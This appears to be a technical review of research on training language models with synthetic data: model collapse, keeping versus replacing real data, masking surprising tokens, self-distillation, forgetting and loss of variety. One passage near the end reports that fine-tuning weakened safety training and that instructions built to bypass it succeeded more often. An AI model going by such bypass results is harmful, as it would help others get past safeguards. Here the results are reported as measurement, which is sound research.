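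They also tried filtering the synthetic stories, using a classifier to score how acceptable the language was and discarding the lowest-scoring 20%. This made the decline considerably worse. Such classifiers tend to prefer common phrasing, so the filter removed unusual writing along with the errors, which is a kind of sharpening. Later results on filtering are mixed. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) cites a proof that filtering by the model's own confidence prevents collapse, and a study in which selection speeds up collapse because the selected data are biased.

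### Replacing data and accumulating it

In the main versions of both experiments, each round's synthetic data replaced all earlier data. The most important reply to the collapse argument is that developers have no reason to throw the earlier data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which each new model trains on the original data and all the synthetic data produced so far.

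In their language experiments, they pretrained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The loss on test stories rose from round to round with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so they ran a third version in which the dataset grew at the same rate but contained only the latest model's output. The loss still rose, though more slowly than with replacement. Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 made the models degrade faster than sampling at 1, as one would expect from sharpening.

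They also explain the difference mathematically, using a chain of linear regressions in which each model fits data generated by earlier ones. If *c* is the error after the first round, the expected error after *n* rounds is:

$$E_{\text{replace}} = c\,n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c$$

With replacement, each round adds its own random error to the errors before it. With accumulation, the newest batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data in round *i*, so its squared error has a weight of 1/*i*². These weights add up to less than 1.65 however many rounds there are. If the developer replaces the data but generates a larger synthetic set each time, the squared-error weights are 1/*i*, and their sum grows slowly without limit.

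| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

*Error as a multiple of the error after the first round*

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) ran the same comparison on fine-tuning in *Collapse or Thrive?*. They used Gemma 2 models from Google with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and their real data was HelpSteer2, an instruction dataset of about 12,500 examples. Over ten rounds, the loss on held-out real data rose when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to the earlier data. These models are much larger than the OPT models in the early experiments, so the results are better evidence about present-day fine-tuning.

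Accumulation takes more compute as the data grow, so Kazdan and colleagues also tested training each model on a fixed-size random sample of everything accumulated so far. The loss was higher than with full accumulation but lower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off.

So the early experiments show that discarding the original data often enough ruins a model, not that training on synthetic data inevitably does. The accumulation result does not depend on human authorship either, because the "real" data that protected the models in the pretraining experiments was TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote.

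Still, a stable average loss does not guarantee that rare content survives. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models to generate pictures of faces. With accumulation, the pictures still varied in major ways, but details such as glasses no longer seemed to appear. Kazdan and colleagues calculated the long-run loss of variety when one repeatedly fits a normal distribution to accumulated data. With batches of *n* samples, the fraction of the original variance that remains is, on average:

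$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

This is 84% for batches of 10 and 98% for batches of 100. With replacement, the variance falls to zero.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs distributions for which a model fits the real data well, but adding one batch of its output, the same size as the real set, can make the next model badly wrong. These examples are artificial and are weak evidence about language models, but they show that accumulation is not always safe.

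### Disagreements about the term "model collapse"

Some of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Three concern the average error on real data: any rise, a catastrophic rise, or growth without limit. Four concern the shape of the output: its variance may shrink to nothing, rare content may disappear, distinct groups may merge or vanish, or the model may produce things that the real data would never contain. The last concerns how much a model gains from more data. *Strong Model Collapse* uses this definition, and finds that in a regression setting, one synthetic example in 1,000 can be enough to stop ever larger training sets from improving performance.

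Researchers can disagree about whether the same result shows that a model has collapsed. In one experiment on generating faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues also criticise the 2023 preprint of the *Nature* paper for moving between definitions. In one of its theorems, a normal distribution is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. Its variance shrinks to zero, and its distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The distance grows because the mean drifts at random, not because the variance shrinks. In the preprint's language experiment, perplexity rose, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above its starting level. This is not collapse by several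 of the eight definitions, but the preprint counts it as collapse because later models wrote text that the original model would never have produced.

In the simple copying model described above, the number of rounds before only one item is left grows with the number of samples per round. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that total collapse is not a practical threat at the scale of modern training sets. But rare items disappear far sooner, and one that appears about once per set is more likely than not to be gone after two rounds.

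They forecast that average error in pretraining will not grow catastrophically as long as real data stays in the mix. But they do expect models to lose some rare content, and say it is unclear how much or how fast. Some of the strongest critics of the collapse argument therefore support the more modest case for human data.

### The 2026 reports about small amounts of real data

In May and June 2026, several news outlets reported that a very small amount of real data can prevent collapse. Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, presented the finding as a possible way to protect future versions of ChatGPT. The research behind these reports, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), studied fairly simple statistical models called exponential families, not language models. According to Scientific Frontline's *Stopping AI Model Collapse and Data Cannibalism* (2026),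 the version published in *Physical Review Letters* adds evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and the group hopes to test larger models later.

One example is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts, such as the number of calls an office receives in an hour. In each round, the current model generates a set of counts, and the next model uses their average as its estimate of the mean. If the average is too low by chance, the next model starts from the lower value, and nothing corrects the error. Eventually every count in a set is zero, and all later models generate only zeros.

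One real count in every round is enough to prevent this, because it pulls the estimate back towards the true mean. It works no matter how many synthetic counts there are, because a larger synthetic set weakens this pull but reduces the variance of the random errors in the same proportion.

An estimate that avoids collapse can still be inaccurate. Jangjoo and colleagues' formula implies that if the true mean is μ and each round includes *m* real counts, the estimate keeps varying around μ with a variance of μ/(2*m*). If μ is 4 and there is one real count per round, the standard deviation is 1.4, so the estimate will often be wrong by a third or more. With 50 real counts per round, the standard deviation is 0.2. They warn that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from the one they analyse.

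*ForTIFAI* (2025), covered in Parker's September 2026 report *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, describes a way to delay collapse in language models that doesn't involve adding real data. The method changes the loss so that training ignores any token to which the model already gives a probability above a set threshold. Models tend to be more confident about text they generated themselves, so this reduces the influence of synthetic text and gives more weight to less predictable tokens. Models trained this way tolerated about 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed.

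### A single round of fine-tuning

The collapse experiments are weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, because the damage built up over repeated rounds, while ordinary fine-tuning has a single round and a fixed teacher. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output. In its analysis, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the model supplying the data learned only from stable sources. The paper defines collapse as the models' estimates becoming unstable, so a model that avoids collapse could still lose some rare content.

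In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the step from Model 1 to Model 2 comes closest to a single round of training on synthetic data. Both started from the same pretrained model, but Model 1 trained on human text and Model 2 on Model 1's output. Variety in wording fell from 44.2 to 43.1 for stories, from 68.5 to 64.1 for news and from 48.3 to 39.8 for abstracts. Variety in structure fell for stories but rose slightly on the other two tasks. Replacing all the human data once therefore reduced some kinds of variety, but the losses were small except in the wording of abstracts and the structure of stories. These results also come from a weak teacher with sharpened sampling.

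Sharpening can still do harm in one round. In the example with three answers, a student that perfectly learned the original frequencies would give answer C 5% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 0.7. A student that perfectly learned the teacher's sharpened frequencies would give it 2% of the time at the same temperature. A developer can avoid most of this drop by sampling the teacher at a temperature of 1, but the data will then contain more mistakes.

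Experiments that vary the mixture directly give better evidence for keeping some human data in a single round of training. Ashok and May, for example, found that replacing the last 10% of human examples with synthetic ones caused most of the drop in performance.

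## The case that model-written data protects general capability

Fine-tuning a model on human answers can damage skills unrelated to the target task, and fine-tuning it on its own answers often does less damage. Human answers contain words, steps and notation that the model would rarely have produced, so it has to change more to imitate them than to reproduce a correct answer in its own style. On this view, training does less damage to general capability when the text is closer to what the model would already write, and model-written text helps mainly because it tends to be closer than human text.

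### How surprising tokens change a model

At each position in a text, a language model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. If the logits are *z*, the probability of token *v* is:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the training text has token *c* at this position. The loss is −log *p*_c, and its derivatives are:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - 1 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v \quad (v \neq c)$$

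To lower the loss, training raises the target token's logit in proportion to 1 − *p*_c, where *p*_c is the probability the model assigns to that token. It lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's own probability.

| Probability of the given token | Loss | Perplexity of the token (1/*p*) | Strength of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
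| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.10 |

The gradient for the surprising token in the first row is nearly ten times as large as the gradient for the expected token in the last. The model uses the same weights for every other prompt, so larger changes to them are more likely to disturb other skills. But the formula describes only the logits at one position. How far the weights move also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and on whether the gradients from different examples add up or cancel out.

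When the student trains on text it sampled from itself at a temperature of 1, the pulls on each logit cancel on average. Each token appears as often as its probability implies, so the expected derivative for any logit is *p*_v − *p*_v = 0. Training on raw samples therefore has no systematic effect at first. Developers usually keep only the correct answers, so that training makes correct answers more probable and wrong ones less probable.

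### Human answers and the model's own answers

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-following models on one task at a time and tested them on four others. When the target task was MBPP, a set of short Python problems with 374 training examples, the other four were competition maths (MATH), school maths (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and database queries (BIRD).

They compared three versions of the training answers. The ground-truth version used the dataset's human solutions. For the self-generated version, the student typically wrote 32 answers to each problem at a temperature of 0.7, and they kept those that agreed with the human solution. For the rephrased version, the student saw the human solution and rewrote it in its own style. They checked the final answers of the rephrased solutions but not the reasoning.

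They then measured each version's perplexity under the student before training. Perplexity is normally the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The paper's formula omits the logarithm and puts the minus sign outside the exponential, which would make every perplexity negative, so it is presumably a misprint. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, the human MBPP answers had an average perplexity of 4.83 and the model's own answers 1.16, equivalent to typical token probabilities of about 0.21 and 0.86. Part of the gap arises because the student sampled its answers at a low temperature, which sharpens the distribution towards the most probable tokens.

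The table shows what happened to Llama 3 8B Instruct. Backward transfer is the average relative change on the four other tasks.

| Target task | Training answers | Perplexity | Target accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (59.3% before training) | Human | 4.83 | 57.9% | −34.7% |
| | Rephrased | 1.69 | 54.1% | −5.3% |
| | Self-generated | 1.16 | 61.6% | +3.1% |
| | Human, surprising tokens masked | | 61.1% | −0.2% |
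| MATH (31.4% before training) | Human | 2.45 | 25.8% | −14.1% |
| | Rephrased | 2.11 | 32.9% | −1.1% |
| | Self-generated | 1.34 | 34.4% | +0.3% |
| | Human, surprising tokens masked | | 33.4% | −0.3% |

Models trained on the human answers did badly even on the target tasks. Average perplexity may be an unreliable guide to forgetting, since it was almost as high for the rephrased maths answers as for the human ones, yet the rephrased answers caused very little forgetting.

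Just over half of the 34.7% loss came from GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 72.6% to 18.5%. Training on 374 short programs probably changed how the model answered, for example by making it write code or skip the working, rather than erasing its ability to do arithmetic. Another model, Mistral 7B, scored zero on GSM8K after training on human MATH solutions, which also looks like a problem of format. Such a problem is still a loss for users, but it is probably easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

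Human answers did not always give worse results. When Mistral 7B trained on MBPP, its scores on the other tasks rose by an average of 4.9% with human answers and fell by 0.9% with its own. Google's Gemma 2 9B improved by 4.7% on the other tasks after training on the human answers.

### Masking the surprising tokens

To test whether surprising tokens cause the forgetting, Wu and colleagues kept the human answers but excluded those tokens from the loss. They ran the original model over the answers once and marked every token to which it gave a probability below 0.4 (a perplexity above 2.5). During fine-tuning, the model still read the marked tokens as context but was not trained to predict them. This excluded about a quarter of the tokens from the loss and, as the table shows, protected the other tasks nearly as well as self-generated answers did. A developer can therefore get most of the protection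 without synthetic data. Marking the tokens takes a few minutes of computing, whereas generating and filtering the model's own answers took 12 hours or more.

They also tried masking other tokens, using the smaller Gemma 2 2B and the MBPP answers.

| Tokens masked | Backward transfer |
|---|---|
| None | −38.2% |
| Most surprising quarter | +0.4% |
| Only those with a probability below 0.001 (about 6%) | −2.9% |
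| A random quarter | −8.6% |
| Least surprising quarter | −7.9% |

Masking the most surprising tokens worked best, as the perplexity account predicts. But the run in the last row kept all of those tokens and still avoided most of the forgetting, which is hard to explain if surprising tokens cause all of it. The run with no masking may have been unusually unstable, in which case the headline figure overstates the harm from human text.

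The size of the weight changes partly supports this. In Llama, the weights moved by 17.75 units with human answers, 6.53 with self-generated answers and 0.55 with masking. In Gemma 2 2B, though, the rephrased answers moved the weights slightly more than the human answers did (5.78 compared with 5.69) but caused a loss of only 3.2%, so the direction of the change must matter as well as its size.

The learning rate made an even larger difference. When it was 200 times smaller, training Llama on human programs lowered performance on the other tasks by 1.6% instead of 34.7%, and accuracy on the target task was slightly higher. Masking still did better at that rate, improving performance on the other tasks by 1.4%, but a gap of three percentage points could easily be noise. Human answers therefore caused a large drop in performance only under fairly aggressive training, though masking made the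 choice of learning rate matter much less.

### Learning from the student's own attempts

The self-generated answers in these experiments came from the student as it was before training. On-policy methods instead keep sampling new answers as the student changes, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that they cause less forgetting than SFT does. Many of them use reinforcement learning, which requires a way to score each answer the model tries.

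Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, avoid the need for scores with a method called Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT). It needs one example of a good answer, called a demonstration, for each prompt. One model plays both student and teacher:

1. The student sees only the prompt and samples an answer.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, sees the prompt and the demonstration, with an instruction to give a response of its own.
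3. The teacher does not write a response. At each position in the student's answer, it computes how probable every possible next token would be, given what it has seen in the demonstration.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights move 1–5% of the way towards the student's new weights, and the process repeats with a fresh answer.

The demonstration barely changes the probabilities where the student was already doing well, so there is little to learn there. When the student is about to make a mistake, the teacher gives a different token a higher probability. This lets the student learn the content of the demonstration without copying its wording.

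Step 4 needs a measure of how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. With *t* for the teacher's probabilities and *s* for the student's, there are two versions of the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{forward}}=\sum_v t_v\log\frac{t_v}{s_v}\qquad\qquad D_{\text{reverse}}=\sum_v s_v\log\frac{s_v}{t_v}$$

If the teacher gives two wordings probabilities of 50% each and the student gives them 99% and 1%, the forward KL divergence is 1.61 and the reverse is 0.64. The forward version therefore penalises a student more for dropping an option that the teacher would keep. The theory behind SDFT uses the reverse version, but the forward version worked best in practice.

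The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Its average score on six tests of earlier skills was 65.5 before training.

| New task | New-task accuracy before | After SFT | After SDFT | Earlier skills after SFT | Earlier skills after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Using software tools | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
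| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

The largest loss after SFT on chemistry was in following explicit instructions, where the score fell from 74.3 to 35.3, compared with a fall to 66.8 after SDFT. In another experiment, a single model learned all three tasks in turn. With SFT, it lost each skill once it moved on to the next task, but with SDFT it kept them.

GPT-4o wrote the chemistry demonstrations, so this comparison is not between human and synthetic data. Training on another model's text can also cause forgetting, which fits the idea that how familiar the text is to the model being trained matters more than who wrote it. Shenfeld and colleagues also used ordinary SFT to train a student on answers that the teacher had written after seeing the demonstrations. This student did better on the new task than one trained by SFT on the original demonstrations, but worse than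 one trained with SDFT, so familiar text explains only part of SDFT's gain on that task.

SDFT also helped a reasoning model whose training answers contained no reasoning. After SFT on medical answers, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 wrote 29% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. After SDFT, it wrote only 9% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose to 43.7%.

The method takes about four times as long as SFT, and it needs a model that can learn well from an example in its prompt. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it did worse than SFT on the chemistry task, but it did four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. The student also sometimes picks up phrases such as "Based on the text", although it is given no text.

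Retention can also be high because a model has learned little. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained three models on news from after their original training. SFT brought accuracy on questions about the news to between 35% and 48%, while SDFT reached only 6–10%. If the student has no information about an event, its sampled answers are wrong from the start, and the teacher can only give feedback on those wrong answers. SDFT preserved earlier skills best on average, but this may be because the models learned so little of the news.

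Shenfeld and colleagues had found the opposite with facts about natural disasters that happened in 2025. SDFT scored 89% on them and SFT scored 80%. Their teacher saw the source article as well as the answer, and they tuned the settings separately for each method. Zhu and colleagues gave the teacher only the answer and used the same learning rate for every method. SDFT can probably teach new facts, but it seems to need more help than SFT does.

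### A theory of why self-distillation forgets less

In *Learning without Overwriting* (October 2026), Uemura and Suzuki offer a mathematical explanation that treats reasoning as a walk through a graph. Each point is a stage in an argument, such as an equation, and each link is a step to another stage. Points that differ only by routine manipulation form a cluster. Steps within a cluster are easy, but a model has to learn the difficult steps between clusters.

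SFT trains the model on a complete correct path, so it changes the probabilities at every point on the path, including those where the next step is easy. If an earlier task used some of the same points but took different easy steps from them, the new training overwrites the old steps. In this theory, self-distillation gives the teacher a hint that lists only the difficult steps. The updates affect only the points where those steps begin, so the easy steps don't change.

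Let θ be the fraction of the correct paths for the old task that conflict with the new one. If all the old paths were equally likely, then after enough SFT:

$$\text{old-task success} \;\lesssim\; (1-\theta)\times\text{success before the new task}$$

If three of ten old paths conflict, the model keeps at most about 70% of its earlier success rate. Under self-distillation, the theory gives a lower bound on success at old tasks, and training on later tasks does not reduce that bound.

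This result relies on strong assumptions. The original model must already handle nearly all the easy steps, and related tasks must never require different difficult steps from the same point. The hint must also identify exactly the difficult steps, whereas SDFT gives the teacher a whole demonstration. Local updates also preserve any mistakes the model already made in the easy steps, which SFT could have corrected.

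Uemura and Suzuki tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then on probability. Self-distillation preserved the model's algebra skills, while SFT sharply reduced them. But they designed the hints to change the teacher's preferences only where the student went wrong, and they limited the size of each change. The experiment therefore supports the claim that local updates protect old skills, but it doesn't show that ordinary self-distillation makes updates this local.

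### The answers, the divergence and the learning rate

SFT and on-policy methods differ in more than who writes the answers, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar separated three of the differences in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (September 2026). They trained a one-billion-parameter student to match a related eight-billion-parameter teacher on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. They varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers, whether the loss used forward or reverse KL, and whether the learning rate was low or five times higher.

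Forgetting depended little on whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers. With either set of answers, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the low learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the high rate. The best accuracy on the target tasks was 72% with the student's answers and 73% with the teacher's. With forward KL, accuracy on the target tasks was almost as high at the low learning rate as at the high rate, so the forgetting at the high rate brought almost no benefit.

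These results weaken the claim that on-policy data is inherently protective, but they don't test human text. Both data sources were models from the same family, and the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities at each position. With forward KL, the derivative for each logit is *s*_v − *t*_v, the student's probability for token *v* minus the teacher's. SFT is the special case in which *t* is 1 for the token in the training text and 0 for every other token, so its gradient can be much larger. For example, when the student gives a token a low probability, a teacher that gives it a probability of 0.3 pushes up its logit less than a human text that contains it.

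The students also had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the answers were short. On-policy answers did raise scores by 10–15% on a harder version of the arithmetic task that the students had not trained on.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026) also links forgetting to the learning rate. It finds that SFT runs with similar gains on a new task can differ greatly in how much they forget, with little forgetting at low learning rates. Both SFT and SDFT can cause severe forgetting if developers choose settings only for the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings this way, by accuracy on the target task, so their SFT results show what a developer who ignores retention might get. A more careful developer could probably do better.

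### Which models learn well from each other

If only familiarity mattered, a developer could measure the perplexity of several synthetic sets and choose the one with the lowest. Wu and colleagues found some support for this. When they trained Llama on MBPP answers from several models, including GPT-4o, the sets with higher perplexity tended to cause more forgetting.

Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues found in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (May 2026) that average likelihood can fail as a guide. They generated text from base models, which have had no instruction training, with only the marker that begins a document as input. They used no correct answers and did not filter the text. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on about five million tokens from each of four models.

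The smaller Qwen2.5 student gained most from its own text, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model in the same series. Text from Qwen3-8B helped less, although Qwen3-8B is more capable than Qwen2.5-7B. Text from Llama-3.2-1B helped least and often did harm. A Llama student gained no more from Qwen's text than from its own, and did worse with Qwen's text on two benchmarks, so the results were not simply due to Qwen's text being better.

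At a sampling temperature of 1.25, the average negative log-probability per token under the Qwen student was 9.10 for its own text and 9.01 for Llama's. Although these averages were nearly the same, training on Qwen's text improved the student's reasoning, while training on Llama's left it unchanged or made it worse. Both averages correspond to perplexities of over 8,000, so much of the text must have been close to gibberish, and neither set should have helped if low perplexity alone explained the benefit.

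This limits the account more than it refutes it. Two sets with the same average can have their surprising tokens in different places. The training also used a very low learning rate, which would have limited any damage. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that text from a related model changes the student in directions that reinforce abilities it already has, but they did not measure those directions, so this remains a hypothesis. It is also unclear how far a result about unprompted text applies to instruction data.

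Training a model on its own text can also harm its general capability. Llama-3.2-1B did not improve at maths after training on its own output, and its programming score fell substantially. Training on general text from a public pretraining collection also lowered the programming score, so the damage did not depend on the source of the text.

### Whether familiar text narrows the answers

Training on text to which a model already assigns high probability may preserve its skills but make its answers more alike. The rare phrasings that change the weights most are also part of the variety that human text adds, so filtering them out reduces that variety too. Self-distillation narrows the range of answers further when the demonstrations are the student's own correct answers. Most of these use the student's most common method, and a teacher given one as a demonstration assigns higher probability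 to answers that resemble it.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derive the student that this process would ideally produce. Let π₀(*y*) be the original model's probability of answer *y*, and π₀(*y* | *d*) its probability after seeing demonstration *d*. Then:

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_d\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid d)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]\right)$$

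The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the student close to the original model. Suppose a problem has two correct methods, and the model uses the first twice as often as the second. Ideal reinforcement learning gives both methods the same score and keeps the ratio at 2 to 1. If the demonstrations on average double the first method's probability relative to the second, self-distillation with β = 0 raises the ratio to 4 to 1. Repeated updates can raise it further, because more of the demonstrations then use the more common method.

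They tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs that had several valid routes, some shorter than others. The self-distilled model did well on its first attempt, but extra attempts solved few new problems, and its answers used the narrowest range of routes. When they removed links so that fewer routes worked, it failed completely. On multiple-choice science questions, it beat the model trained with reinforcement learning on the first attempt but gained little from more attempts. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that the wording of answers to the same prompt also generally overlapped more after self-distillation than after reinforcement learning.

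Both comparisons are with reinforcement learning, so they do not show that self-distillation narrows a model more than SFT on human answers. SFT can also remove alternatives, as Zhu and colleagues found at positions in tool-use answers where several next tokens were plausible. The original model gave its five most probable tokens a combined probability of 0.88. After SFT on the fixed answers, the combined probability of those five tokens was 0.05, and the token in the training answer had a probability of 0.94.

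Few experiments have measured forgetting and variety together. Shenfeld and colleagues tested earlier skills to measure forgetting and used pass@k on the new tasks to assess variety. The SDFT model had a higher pass@k than both the original model and the SFT model for k up to 128. This is evidence against a severe loss of variety, although pass@k does not measure whether the solutions differed from one another. The demonstrations came from outside the student, which may explain why Shenfeld and colleagues found less narrowing than Nicolicioiu and colleagues did.

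Piskorz and colleagues found that on arithmetic problems, models trained with forward KL gained more from having ten attempts instead of one than models trained with reverse KL, even when first-attempt accuracy was similar. The choice of divergence affected this gain more than who wrote the answers did. Developers who use on-policy data can therefore avoid some of the narrowing by changing the loss.

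In the experiments with human answers, Wu and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 100 maths problems and measured their overlap with Self-BLEU, where a higher score means the answers are more alike. The score was 20.5 before training, 40.3 after training on human programs, and 40.8 after the same training with surprising tokens masked. Masking thus reduced forgetting without making the answers noticeably more alike than training without it, but both kinds of training roughly doubled the overlap. Wu and colleagues did not report Self-BLEU for training on self-generated answers, which would test the objection most directly.

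Alemohammad and colleagues measured a different kind of loss, the loss of memorised text. They trained Pythia-6.9B, an open model with a documented pretraining set, on its own unprompted text, and its scores on standard benchmarks rose by one or two points. But when they gave it the openings of 30,000 passages from its pretraining data, it could continue only 34 word for word, down from about 540. They present this as a benefit, since it makes private or copyrighted text harder to extract. But the model also gave lower probabilities to the true continuations, so it had moved away from the human text it first learned from.

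## The case that variety and checking matter more than authorship

The third view is that narrow training data harms a model regardless of who or what wrote it. A small group of annotators following one style guide can produce answers as repetitive as those of a single chatbot. With synthetic data, a developer can also generate more of whatever is missing and discard answers that fail a check. If these steps can make synthetic data as broad and as correct as human data, the share of synthetic data in the training set should matter little.

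### One teacher, four teachers and people

Schaffelder and Gatt tested part of this view in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* by keeping the prompts the same and changing the source of the answers. They took about 13,500 training prompts from Dolly, a human-written collection from Databricks, and kept another 1,500 for testing. One training set had the original human answers, another had answers from a single Llama 3.1 model, and a third had answers from four models by different developers, each covering a quarter of the prompts. They then fine-tuned the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models that wrote answers for the 8B model were about its size, while the 70B model was also trained on answers from medium-sized and large models, including GPT-4o.

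The human and synthetic answers were quite different:

| | Human answers | Synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 78.5 | 243.2 |
| Variety of wording within an answer | 89.2 | 79.6 |
| Variety of meaning (mean cosine distance) | 0.971 | 0.951 |
| Median perplexity under the 8B student | 7.04 | 1.32 (its own), 2.60 (other small models) |

Variety of wording here is 100 × (1 − Self-BLEU), calculated within each answer, so a low score means an answer repeats its own phrases. None of the 12 teacher models matched the human score. Gemma 2 9B came closest at 86.5, and Llama 3.1 8B was last at 75.8. Length may explain part of the gap.

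Human answers also had a larger vocabulary. Schaffelder and Gatt fitted the curve *V* = *Kn*^β to each writer's vocabulary, where *V* is the number of different words in a text of *n* words. The curves imply that a million words of human answers contain about 64,000 different words, compared with 42,000 to 48,000 for the teachers. However, that much human text covers about three times as many questions, so some of the extra vocabulary comes from the wider range of topics.

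After fine-tuning, each 8B model answered the test prompts once:

| Training answers | Original 8B model's perplexity on the new model's answers | New model's perplexity on human answers | Variety of wording within answers | Variety of wording between answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.30 | 8.33 | 75.1 | 55.1 |
| One teacher | 1.26 | 11.04 | 73.1 | 53.7 |
| Four teachers | 1.38 | 6.88 | 75.5 | 53.0 |
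| People | 2.68 | 4.34 | 76.6 | 52.1 |

Training on one teacher's answers made the model's output more predictable to the original model and made the trained model worse at predicting human text. Using four teachers reversed both effects, but the gains were smaller than with human answers. The original model's perplexity on the trained model's output rose by 0.08 with four teachers and by 1.38 with human answers. Four teachers improved the prediction of human text about a third as much as human answers did. The model trained on human answers had an advantage in that second comparison because the test answers came from the same collection and shared its short style.

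The 70B student gained more from having several teachers. With four medium-sized teachers, it got about two thirds of the improvement in predicting human text. With four large ones, it scored 61.7 for variety of wording between answers, about the same as its 61.5 with human answers. Human answers still gave better results on the other measures, except variety of meaning, which did not differ significantly between any of the trained models.

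The figure of 2.68 probably overstates the benefit of human data, because clumsy text also has high perplexity. Llama 3.1 70B, acting as judge, rated the quality of the human-trained 8B model's answers to a set of harmful requests at 2.8 out of 5, and those of both synthetic-trained models at 4.9. The judge tends to rate model-written text higher, but some of the human-trained model's answers were plainly bad. When asked how to steal from an office, the human-trained model listed 52 suggestions, many nearly identical.

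Fine-tuning on human answers also weakened the model's safety training most when harmful requests were direct. After it, the 8B model gave seriously harmful responses to 47% of these requests, compared with 1% before fine-tuning, 4% after fine-tuning on one teacher's answers and 2% with four teachers. This fits the view that unfamiliar text changes a model more. But when the requests included instructions designed to bypass the safety training, the models trained on synthetic answers did worse, at 66% with one teacher and 59% with four, compared with 54% with human answers and 38% before fine-tuning.

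In the comparison between one and four teachers, the single teacher was always a Llama model, and for the 8B student it was the student itself. Most of the four-teacher set came from other model families, so a single teacher from another family might have done as well as four. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the number of sources from the effects of differences in style and safety training.

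### Adding variety on purpose

Mixing answers from several teacher models at random doesn't always add variety. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) had five models answer the Alpaca prompts, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a randomly chosen answer to each prompt. Its score for varied vocabulary (MTLD, roughly the number of words a text runs before it becomes repetitive) fell from 56.4 to 53.8.

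Choosing answers for a desired trait, a method called active inheritance, gave better results. If *f* measures the trait and a prompt *x* has candidate answers *y*₁ to *y*_k, the answer with the highest *f*(*x*, *y*) goes into the training set. The function can be anything a program can compute and does not have to be part of the loss. The developer does not need access to the teacher's internal probabilities.

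| Source of candidate answers | Score before training | After training on random answers | After training on the most varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 56.4 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Llama 2 7B alone (ten answers per prompt) | 56.4 | 63.1 | 72.9 |

One model sampled ten times gave better results than five different models. Choosing the least toxic answers reduced toxicity, and general performance held up in both cases.

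But MTLD measures variety within a text, so a model could score well while giving everyone much the same answer. Selecting for one trait can also change others. When the retrained model was asked which country first put astronauts on the Moon, its answer scored 56 instead of 28, but it added a section of information that nobody had requested.

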